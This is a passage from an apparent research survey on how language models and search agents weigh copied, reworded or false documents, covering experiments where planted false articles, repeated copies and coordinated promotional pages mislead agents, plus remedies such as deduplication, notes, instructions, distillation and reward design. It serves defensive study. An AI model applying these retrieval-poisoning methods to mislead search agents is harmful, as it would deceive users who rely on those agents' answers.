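If the two users are independent, the log-odds rule gives their answer the same weight whether they appear in two separate tables or share one, and it gives no weight to a second copy of one user's table. All 13 models instead preferred the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even when both copies came from one user. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government's answer.

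Arguably, two users with identical tables have probably copied from each other. That would be a reason to ignore the second user, but it can't justify a 30-point shift for one user's duplicate.

Most models also preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared once. This preference for repetition was stronger when neither table had a source, so the source labels did have some influence. People similarly rate a statement as more accurate after seeing it repeated, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

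### Paraphrases and split passages

Naphade tested repetition that is harder to spot. Four models answered 200 questions without documents, and then with up to ten documents that all contradicted their first answer. The documents were either different web pages or machine-written rewordings of one page. All four models changed their answers more often with the rewordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 75.6% of the time with rewordings and 63.7% with different pages.

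When answers changed, they did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different pages, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-70B, rewordings became more persuasive than different pages only after the first one or two documents.

None of those documents supported the model's original answer. In the second experiment, where the input already contained one page for each side, repetition had less influence, and different pages affected Llama-3.1-70B more than rewordings did. Rewordings still had more effect in some tests of smaller models. This experiment is more relevant to contradictory documents, and its results are better, though repetition still had some effect.

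Repetition also does little to help a model find the right answer. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), adding different documents raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model's size. Adding duplicates or paraphrases helped clearly less, and the difference between the two was at most about 4 points.

The way software splits a page into records can change how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, took four 40-word passages from one document and showed them to a model as either one record or four, keeping the words and their order the same. Across four small models, splitting the record raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record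 lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

Neither effect changed direction in a control where the two versions had the same number of slots, the same headings and the same length. But the effect reversed for some models in a further test with invented advertising campaigns. A retrieval system that splits a long blog post into four passages and keeps a short register entry as one may therefore favour the blog before the model compares their quality.

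### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is in the news. Software compared runs of five words across 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing and the true share is probably higher.

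The researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs to find out why they matched.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets printed the same news agency story | 52 |
| The outlets had the same owner and shared content | 40 |
| One or both outlets had licensed the article | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| False match, such as two login pages | 27 |

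Removing standard text before the comparison eliminated most false matches and left the overall share at 18.9%. Most groups of copies contained only two outlets, but 165 contained more than ten. A claim that appears in a dozen newspapers may therefore come from one reporter.

### Reprints and provenance notes

Metales and colleagues then tested whether copies mislead a model that decides which news claims another model should learn. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, such as which city someone was born in. Each report was a single sentence from an invented outlet. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. Some tests included a note that all the reports were versions of one story. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

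| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and the note | Three differently worded reports | Three differently worded reports and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 | 57 |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

The jumps from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4 suggest miscounting but aren't conclusive, because three reporters who each checked a birthplace could easily write the same short sentence. Both models accepted about as many claims with the note as without it, which is stronger evidence of miscounting because the note states that there is only one source.

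When all three identical reports came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Unlike the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 apparently accepted repeated claims only when the reports named several outlets. Adding more copies sometimes reduced acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4 with ten identical reports.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have the opposite problem. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, and three copies of a story should count about as much as one report. But when given the copies with the note, it accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the reports once.

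The forced choice between true and false exaggerates this problem. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the claims with a single report and for all of them with the note. Those two results are close, and "Unsure" is a sensible response to one unverified report about a stranger.

A table listing each report's original source worked better than the note for some models. It reduced acceptance to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, but phi4 still accepted 88%. A false note that the reports were independent had no significant effect on any model.

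### Telling a model to count each source once

A developer can also instruct a model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues told models to identify the sources behind each answer and judge their credibility, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The instruction moved the models' preferences back towards the government source, but only the largest Llama model returned fully to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

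A model can also follow such an instruction too literally, as Shao and colleagues found with the two-source setting they had used to compare counting rules. They generated 2,976 cases with a known correct probability. Each case had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources:

1. Each source received a value that matched the hidden answer with probability $a$.
2. Each source issued three reports. Each report reversed the source's value with probability $e$.
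3. The model saw all six reports, the starting probability of a yes and the numbers behind the process, and then gave its own probability.

A report was right with probability $a(1-e)+(1-a)e$. The researchers kept this at 0.65 while varying $a$ and $e$ to change how far the errors in one source's reports were correlated. With $a=1$ and $e=0.35$, the errors were independent, as if a surveyor had measured a bridge on three separate days. With $a=0.65$ and $e=0$, the second and third reports only repeated the first. Six reports can form only 64 patterns, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability $b$ for each.

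The instruction told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. The researchers measured its benefit as

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{E}\bigl[(q_{\text{plain}}-b)^2-(q_{\text{once}}-b)^2\bigr]$$

where $q_{\text{plain}}$ and $q_{\text{once}}$ are the model's probabilities without and with the instruction. A negative gain means that the instruction moved the answers further from the correct probability.

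| Model | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | about −0.02 | about −0.01 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got worse because their answers had almost no room to improve and they followed the instruction exactly, which meant discarding evidence. Before the instruction, nearly all their answers were already within 0.001 of the correct probability.

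Suppose the reports are independent and the starting odds are even. One source reports yes three times, and the other reports no once and then yes twice. Five reports favour yes and one favours no, so the correct probability of yes is about 92%. Using only the earliest report from each source leaves one yes and one no, which gives a probability of 50%.

The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were highly correlated, because that model had been overcounting them, giving three pure repeats the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna improved by 0.014 at zero correlation, although it hardly followed the rule. Its answers had been too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them in the right direction on average.

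A more careful note did almost no harm and, on average, little good. It explained that copies and rewordings add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The worst average loss for any of the four models was 0.0002, and the average benefit across them was at most 0.0017.

Developers don't know how reliable or correlated retrieved web pages are, so they can't calculate in advance whether an instruction will help. Shao and colleagues suggest testing each model with and without the instruction on questions that have known answers.

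In medicine, several papers often report different results from the same clinical trial, so they are only partly independent. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends linking such papers and keeping the useful information from each. Counting only the first paper would discard the information in the others. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that make the opposite error, giving evidence from the same trial too much credit even though they can recognise that the papers are related.

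### Training a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B to respond to a repeated table as if it had appeared once. They used a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. The teacher was the original model, unchanged, and the student was the same model with a small set of added trainable parameters.

Each training example had two versions. Version $U$ contained two conflicting tables, and version $R$ repeated one of them. Training minimised

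$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\bigr)$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and equals zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's original source preferences when nothing repeats. The second makes its answer to the repeated version match the teacher's answer to the version without repeats. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which put most of the weight on the second term.

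The researchers trained the model on 1,500 examples with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on other facts attributed to governments and social media users. They also told the trained model to consider the credibility of the sources, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction.

| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
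|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

Training reduced the effect of repetition by almost four-fifths, even for source types that weren't in the training examples. But the test used only one small model, verbatim repeats and multiple-choice answers, and Schuster and colleagues note that software could have removed such simple duplicates.

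The training examples also contained no case in which a second, independent source should have changed the answer, so a model trained on them might learn to ignore real agreement along with repetition. *GraphEcho* (2026) could detect this. One of its conditions adds four restatements of a single supporting item, and another provides supporting items from five distinct origins. Only the distinct origins should influence a good model.

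Training can also reward search agents for finding independent sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading rule that passes an answer if its citations include at least two independent sources. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release count as one source. Separate interviews or measurements count as different sources, even when they concern the same event. The grader still has to work out from the text which articles depend on each other.

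### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model miscounts copies, software can remove them before the model reads them. This would also make room in the search results for other pages. But software that finds copies by matching text works only when most of the wording survives. The detector used by Metales and colleagues linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it caught none of the rewrites.

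The researchers therefore looked at names, numbers and quotations, which a rewrite usually keeps. For an earlier report $o$ and a later report $r$, they calculated

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r)\setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

where $E$ is the set of such items in a report. This is the share of the later report's items that the earlier one lacks. If it was below 0.4, they treated the later report as a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 had also added invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

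It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. It can also label contradictory reports as copies, because a report that a minister confirmed a story contains the same names as a report that the minister denied it.

To measure the benefit, Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles and grouped the articles with both detectors. They then gave the judging model the outlet's name and the claim from only the earliest report in each group. The table shows the percentage of false claims the model accepted.

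| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Machine rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Machine rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Two outlets that colluded | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The result for reprints is too favourable, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Removing copies also made the judges accept fewer true claims, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

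Even a good detector can miss enough copies to mislead a simple counting rule. If a detector has an independent 92% chance of catching each of ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%. A missed copy then looks like a second source. In a simulation with this detection rate, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources accepted 57% of the copied lies. In practice, misses may cluster in a few sets of copies. In 20 sets of ten rewrites that the researchers generated, the names-and-numbers test missed at least one copy in only 15% of the sets, compared with 46% if the misses had been independent.

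Reports can have similar wording without sharing an origin, and in one experiment a detector responded almost entirely to wording. Bara varied wording and origin separately in reports written by a language model. Changing how similar the reports looked changed the number of groups the detector found by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of original sources changed it by only 0.04. Liu and colleagues found that four separate sources lost much of their influence when they appeared as one record, so wrongly merging sources matters too.

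### Reworded copies and colluding sources

No remedy handles every kind of false agreement.

| Remedy | Against reworded copies | Against separate sources that collude |
|---|---|---|
| Removing copies by matching text | Fails if a model has rewritten the text | No effect |
| Removing copies by comparing names and numbers | Works well, but less so if the rewrites contain invented details | Almost no effect |
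| Note about shared origin | Helps Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Llama 3.2 or phi4 | Useful only if someone already knows about the collusion |
| Instruction to count each source once | Needs the input to identify the shared source | Counts each colluding source separately |
| Distillation on repeated tables | Untested | Untested, and the training included no such cases |

Removing verbatim copies and machine rewrites is the best-supported way to handle them, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But removal can't help much if the model already accepts a single report. In the simulation, removing copies reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of copied lies only from 75% to 65%.

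A note or an instruction is more useful when the origin of each report is known, as it might be in a company's own document system. A note listing the origins seems safer than an instruction to count each source once, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could already work out the correct weights from that information. For weaker models, removing the copies seems better.

Colluding sources are harder to deal with because neither is a copy of the other. Merging reports more aggressively catches some of them by accident. In the simulation, when the software wrongly merged 30% of separate sources instead of 5%, phi4's acceptance of colluding lies fell from 58% to 48%, but its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 49% to 42%.

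Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text to who owns each outlet, when it published and which agency it credits. Shared mistakes can also reveal a connection, as they did among the online bookstores, but two sites that agree on only one lie would give very little evidence of one.

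## How search agents respond to false pages among accurate ones

A search agent partly chooses which documents it sees. When asked about a bridge, for example, it might answer from the first blog post it finds and never reach the bridge register. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how early evidence influences an agent's later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops searching. The agent can then accurately summarise everything it read and still reach a conclusion that the available evidence as a whole doesn't support.

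### One false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested agents on four invented webs, so that no model could remember the answers. GPT-5 wrote 15,476 articles for 77 sites. The researchers gave each site a credibility score of between 0.1 and 0.4 for 43% of the sites and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the rest. Agents never saw the scores, and unreliable sites published as much as reliable ones, so an agent had to judge a site by its content. The researchers dropped every question that GPT-5 could answer at least half the time without searching, which left 587 questions.

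Each agent had a search tool, which returned ten results with a title, snippet and domain for each, and a tool for opening articles. It could use them for up to 100 rounds. The prompt warned that some sources were unreliable and recommended comparing several. In the second condition, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search's results and left all the accurate articles in place.

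One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles, including a legislative summary and a news report, give $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist and calls the $2.5 million figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

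| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The two smallest models failed almost every question anyway, so their results say nothing about false articles.)

The agents hardly searched more when the sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. More searching wouldn't always have helped, since GPT-5 made 162 calls on one question about a sequence of events and still got the order wrong. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so users couldn't have used confidence to spot the wrong answers.

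People did much better with the same search tool. On a sample of 50 questions from one of the webs, they answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this only as a check that the questions are solvable. Participants apparently saw each question in both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered the true answer from the first time. But memory seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 93% and 18%.

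### A false summary among true records

In *DRNOISE*, a benchmark from July 2026, no document states the true answer outright, whereas several articles do in the penalty example. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must assemble the answer from records, and two separate sets of records lead to it.

In one task, the agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It has to match supplier codes to names in a directory, look up when certificates expire, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. The correct answer is Brindle Components. For the second condition, the researchers added a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication, which the records rule out. The table gives averages over three runs. As before, the deference rate is calculated only from tasks the model answered correctly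 without the false document.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it had few to lose.

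When the false document was present, GPT-5.4 ran 4.5 searches per task, down from 7.1, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. Without the false document, it had solved about 80% of the tasks, so it often succeeded with an incomplete set, and a missing record doesn't by itself explain a wrong answer. Every run that returned the false document also returned at least one true record.

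GPT-5.4's deference rate depended somewhat on the false document's apparent source. It was 84% when the claim came from the trade review, 83% from an official audit report, and 54% from a hedged, anonymous forum post. The model was right to defer less to the forum post, but 54% is still too high, because an anonymous post should rarely outweigh a company's own delivery log.

The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt. These tests used a single run of GPT-5.4, whose accuracy without the added instructions was slightly below the three-run average.

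| Instruction | Accuracy with the false document | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 84.0% |
| Check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28% | 69.1% |
| Don't rely on a summary that states an answer; check it against the records and follow the records | 67% | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records before answering, and follow the records over any summary | 64% | 21.0% |

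The general instruction probably helped so little because a false document that states the answer does "support" it. The last two instructions worked far better, but they describe the kind of false page used, and a developer who doesn't know what form the next one will take can't write so precise a warning. Preferring records to summaries is still a sensible default because records are closer to primary evidence, but it would lead to the wrong answer when a summary corrects an error in the records.

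### Why a larger search budget may not help

*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent has read a false claim and needs $m$ further steps to refute it, such as finding a supplier's code and then its late delivery. Before each search it stops with probability $s$. If it continues, the search completes a step with probability $p$. With no limit on searches, the probability that the agent refutes the claim before it stops is

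$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^{m}$$

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping, a 50% chance of progress and three steps to complete will find the refutation only 30% of the time. Raising its budget from 100 searches to 1,000 would barely help, because in most failures the agent stops before using up its budget. Halving its chance of stopping would raise its success rate to about 55%.

The researchers didn't measure $s$ or $p$ for any real agent. The formula gives a minimum for agents that stop less often than $s$ or progress faster than $p$. It fits the results of both experiments, where agents could use up to 100 rounds but typically used fewer than ten.

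### Eight copies of one false claim

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) examined smaller models but used real text, a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each search returned three passages, and the agent could search up to four times. Each of the 1,114 questions needed at least two steps, such as when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The agent has to find that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, then find the year, 1887, in Hearst's article.

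The researchers left the Hearst article in the collection and added one, three or eight short passages. Each passage stated the same false answer, in this case 1890, in different words and without any support. An agent called Search-R1 searched for Flannery, received three of the added passages, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

Eight copies of a false page overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had got right without them. This range covers five general models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven agents that other teams had trained to search. Larger size did not lower the rate, which was 61% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 63% for the one with 32 billion. These rates are based on a minority of the questions, since the models in the main comparison answered only 17% to 26% correctly without the copies.

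The researchers also tested otherwise identical copies that gave the true answer, to separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of any direct claim. Eight true copies raised accuracy to between 48% and 57%, and eight false ones lowered it to between 5% and 9%. Both reduced Search-R1's searches from about 2.5 per question to 1.9. The agent apparently stopped searching once a passage stated an answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

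Yang and colleagues then divided the runs of three agents by whether the agent had retrieved the primary evidence, such as the Hearst article. They counted only questions that the agent had answered correctly without the copies.

| | One false copy | Eight false copies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the primary evidence | 53–72% | 20–31% |
| Deference rate when they did | 27–39% | 25–34% |
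| Deference rate when they didn't | 52–66% | 70–85% |

Once an agent had the primary evidence, eight copies of a false page were no more persuasive than one. Agents did better in this respect than models given repeated tables in a fixed input, whose choices shifted because of repetition alone. Extra copies did harm mainly by filling the three places in the search results and leading the agent to stop searching early.

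### A reward that makes wrong answers costly

Reinforcement learning taught Search-R1 to search. The model attempted many questions, and training strengthened whatever behaviour earned the most reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In an ordinary collection, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, so this reward favours stopping at that passage. Search-R1's deference rate was four to five percentage points higher than that of the model it started from.

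The same reward discourages abstention because a wrong guess carries no penalty. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way and then removed the primary evidence from the collection, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

Their alternative gives the following rewards:

- 1 point for a correct answer after retrieving the primary evidence, or for abstaining when the researchers have removed that evidence
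- 0.25 points for a correct answer without retrieving the evidence
- 0 points for abstaining when the evidence was available
- a loss of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer

Suppose an agent has retrieved the evidence and its answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

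With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. The researchers used a penalty of only 0.1, which lowers it to about 9%, so once the agent has the evidence, it still earns more reward on average by answering even when that evidence is weak.

The threshold for answering is higher without the evidence, because a correct answer earns only 0.25 points. With the same penalty, the threshold is 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the evidence is missing from the collection, abstaining earns 0.1 points on average, and the threshold rises to about 57%.

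A standard step in this kind of training can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The training method compares several attempts at one question, subtracts their average reward, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If three attempts abstain and three give wrong answers, the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1 for any positive value of $\lambda$, so a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 10. Agents trained this way soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions they could have answered. Yang and colleagues solved this by leaving out the division.

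A reward can only strengthen behaviour a model already shows sometimes, and the untrained models rarely searched past the copies. The researchers therefore began by giving a larger model hints about which articles led to the answer. They kept its successful searches, deleted the hints, and trained the smaller model to imitate them before introducing the reward. They also added a bonus for retrieving useful articles. The agent received it whether it answered or abstained, so the thresholds stayed the same.

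The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, this time as a share of all questions except in the first row.

| | Untrained | Trained with the ordinary reward | Trained with EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference rate with eight copies | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Retrieved the primary evidence, eight copies | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
| Answered correctly, eight copies | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstained when the evidence was missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

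Training halved the Qwen agent's deference rate and cut a Llama model's from 70.0% to 30.6%. But the Qwen agent still answered only one question in six correctly when there were eight copies. Its deference rate also rose from 19% to 39% when the copies came from a different language model than the one used in its training.

Abstention improved less than it appears to in the table. The trained Qwen agent abstained on 38% of questions when the evidence was missing, but also on 28% when it was present. The Llama agent did better, abstaining on 53% and 25% respectively.

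The penalty for wrong answers did little to make the agent resist copies. Without it, the deference rate was still 29%, although abstention on missing evidence fell to 21%. Imitating good searches mattered far more, since an agent that skipped this stage and the other additions had a deference rate of 69%. Filtering out copies before the model reads them, by grouping similar passages and discarding suspicious groups, cut the untrained model's deference rate to 23%. This was lower than training achieved, but the model then answered only 9% of questions correctly. Combining the filter with training gave the best results, with 13% deference and 19% accuracy.

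### Failing to find the evidence or failing to use it

Yang and colleagues conclude that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it and fail because they don't reach it. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly when the researchers put all the records for a task into its input along with the false document, compared with 12 when it had to search. This supports the conclusion because it shows that the model could combine the records and reject the false claim on most tasks.

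However, the benchmark's researchers also read three failed runs closely and found two in which GPT-5.4 had already received the refuting evidence.

| Question | What the search had returned | What GPT-5.4 did |
|---|---|---|
| The code name of an experiment | Records that fitted both the true and the false answer | Stopped after two searches and gave the false answer |
| Which branch met three conditions, one of them a working battery in June | A record listing the false branch's battery as under maintenance | Gave the false branch |
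| Which supplier had a valid certificate and three punctual deliveries in April | Records identifying the right supplier, and one showing that the other's 11:30 delivery arrived at 12:06 | Searched twice more, saw the late delivery again, and named the late supplier |

In the third case, the agent searched nine times, compared with five without the false document. The researchers picked these runs to illustrate different failures, so the runs don't show how common each kind of failure is.

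Some results in *EchoSpec* also suggest that agents weigh evidence poorly. Agents that had retrieved the primary evidence had a deference rate of 25% to 34%, which is lower than 70% to 85% but isn't low. After training, the rate fell to 6% on one test set and 13% on the other, which suggests that the untrained agents hadn't been using the evidence well. The comparison may also overstate how much retrieving the evidence helped, because questions on which an agent finds the evidence are probably easier in other ways.

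Agents that were required to keep searching still deferred much more often than the trained Qwen agent. When software made Search-R1 search at least three times, it retrieved the primary evidence for 29.5% of the questions despite eight copies, slightly more often than the Qwen agent did. Yet its deference rate was 55.5%, nearly twice the Qwen agent's. Other agents with this requirement, some of which were also told to verify, had rates between 54% and 59%.

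What an agent searches for may explain part of this. One question was who wrote a particular Brandi Carlile song. Search-R1 found copies that named Tim Hanseroth and searched for him next, whereas the trained agent searched for the song. The results showed Search-R1 that Tim does write songs for Carlile, and it treated this as confirmation, but the writer was his twin brother Phil.

GPT-5.4 did well when everything was in its input, so its larger problem seems to be finding the evidence. The smaller models have trouble both finding the evidence and using it. An instruction to search more addresses only the first problem, and not very well if the agent uses the extra searches to look into the false answer.

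### Search rank and timing

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat the top search result as the most trustworthy. But they only compared having a false article ranked first with having no false article, so their experiment can't show whether its position mattered.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied where false documents appeared among live search results. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source research agents, each running on three different models. Without the false documents, no report adopted the false conclusions. With them, an average of 66.2% of reports did when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found that a false page's rank made little difference, in a separate test with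 real Google results.

Order may matter more when a model can't choose what to read. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models one true and one false passage. The models switched from a correct answer to the false one in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first, and in 3.9% when the true passage came first.

For agents, timing had a much larger effect than rank. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, 40.5% of the reports adopted the false conclusion when the false documents entered before the research began, 44.2% when they entered during the research, and 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that sees a false claim early still has time to find evidence against it. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question, and the agents' accuracy fell by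 5.9 points on average. These documents also did more harm when the agents saw them late.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models had identified as false when asked to check them with a search tool. Three of those models powered the agents, which still often adopted the documents' conclusions. In simpler tests, too, models failed to act on their judgements of sources. The agents' adoption rates ranged from 60% to 76%, depending on the model. The range fell to 37% to 57% when a single agent was asked to verify evidence throughout its work, and to 20% to 58% when a second agent checked the finished report. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again.

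### Newer models and real search results

Chen and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the ten Google results with pages promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the agent recommended it.

| Model | All types of false page | One page that looks official | Three pages that seem to agree independently |
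|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% |

Recommendations became more common as the number of different sources grew, but repeating one source had no effect. A careful reader would respond the same way to independent sources, but here the same attacker controlled all of them, and the agents had no easy way to know.

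Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may partly reflect a general reluctance to recommend things. In a side test on add-on software for AI agents, it rejected a real product, OpenClaw, in eight of ten cases that contained no false pages.

GPT-5.4-mini almost never recommended the promoted product, while the larger GPT-5.4 gave the false answer on about 80% of the *DRNOISE* tasks it could otherwise solve. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model has already learned something about health insurance or antivirus software, and at least seven of the ten search results for the product questions were genuine pages that addressed the question directly. In *DRNOISE*, the companies were fictional, and the only document that stated an answer was false. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63%.

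False documents also misled a complete research product, Gemini Deep Research. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of its reports when Zhu and colleagues gave it one false document and in 54% when they gave it three. However, they had to supply the documents as local files, which a product might reasonably trust more than a web page. None of these experiments tested an agent running on a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model. Models from these families did well in the tests of collection dates and track records, so the older results may well overstate how easily a single page misleads the best current agents.

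False pages certainly do reach agents on the open web. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a comparison of one agent's answers with and without Google. With search, it became more inclined to accept risky medical treatments, often because it had retrieved unreliable sources such as anecdotal blogs. The controlled experiments make such pages more harmful in several ways:

- Shah and Ozgur guaranteed the false article first place, which a real attacker would have to win from the search engine.
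- Eight copies could fill every place in *EchoSpec* because each search returned only three passages.
- The agents in *EchoSpec* received no information about where a passage came from, and the invented sites in *Synthetic Web* had no reputation outside the experiment, so a model couldn't use what it knew about real publishers.

In other ways, the experiments are easier for agents than real searches. Each false page supported one claim, and nobody adapted it to the agent's next query. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that cross-checking often reduces the effect of a single false page, but that an attacker who can add one page to the results of every query succeeds much more often. The collection also always contained the accurate evidence, except where researchers removed it on purpose. For a question about a minor bridge, the opening-day newspaper may exist only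 on paper, and an agent could search indefinitely and find nothing better than the blogs.

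## Benchmarks for answering from conflicting documents

In the search experiments, every question had one true answer, so researchers could count how often a false page led a model to answer incorrectly. Many real conflicts have no single true answer, so anyone who builds a benchmark from them must first decide what a model should write.

### Four kinds of correct answer

A model that reads contradictory passages can choose one answer, give several, report a dispute or abstain.

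| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | A passage is outdated or false, or the passages differ only in detail | "Season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on April 4, 2017." |
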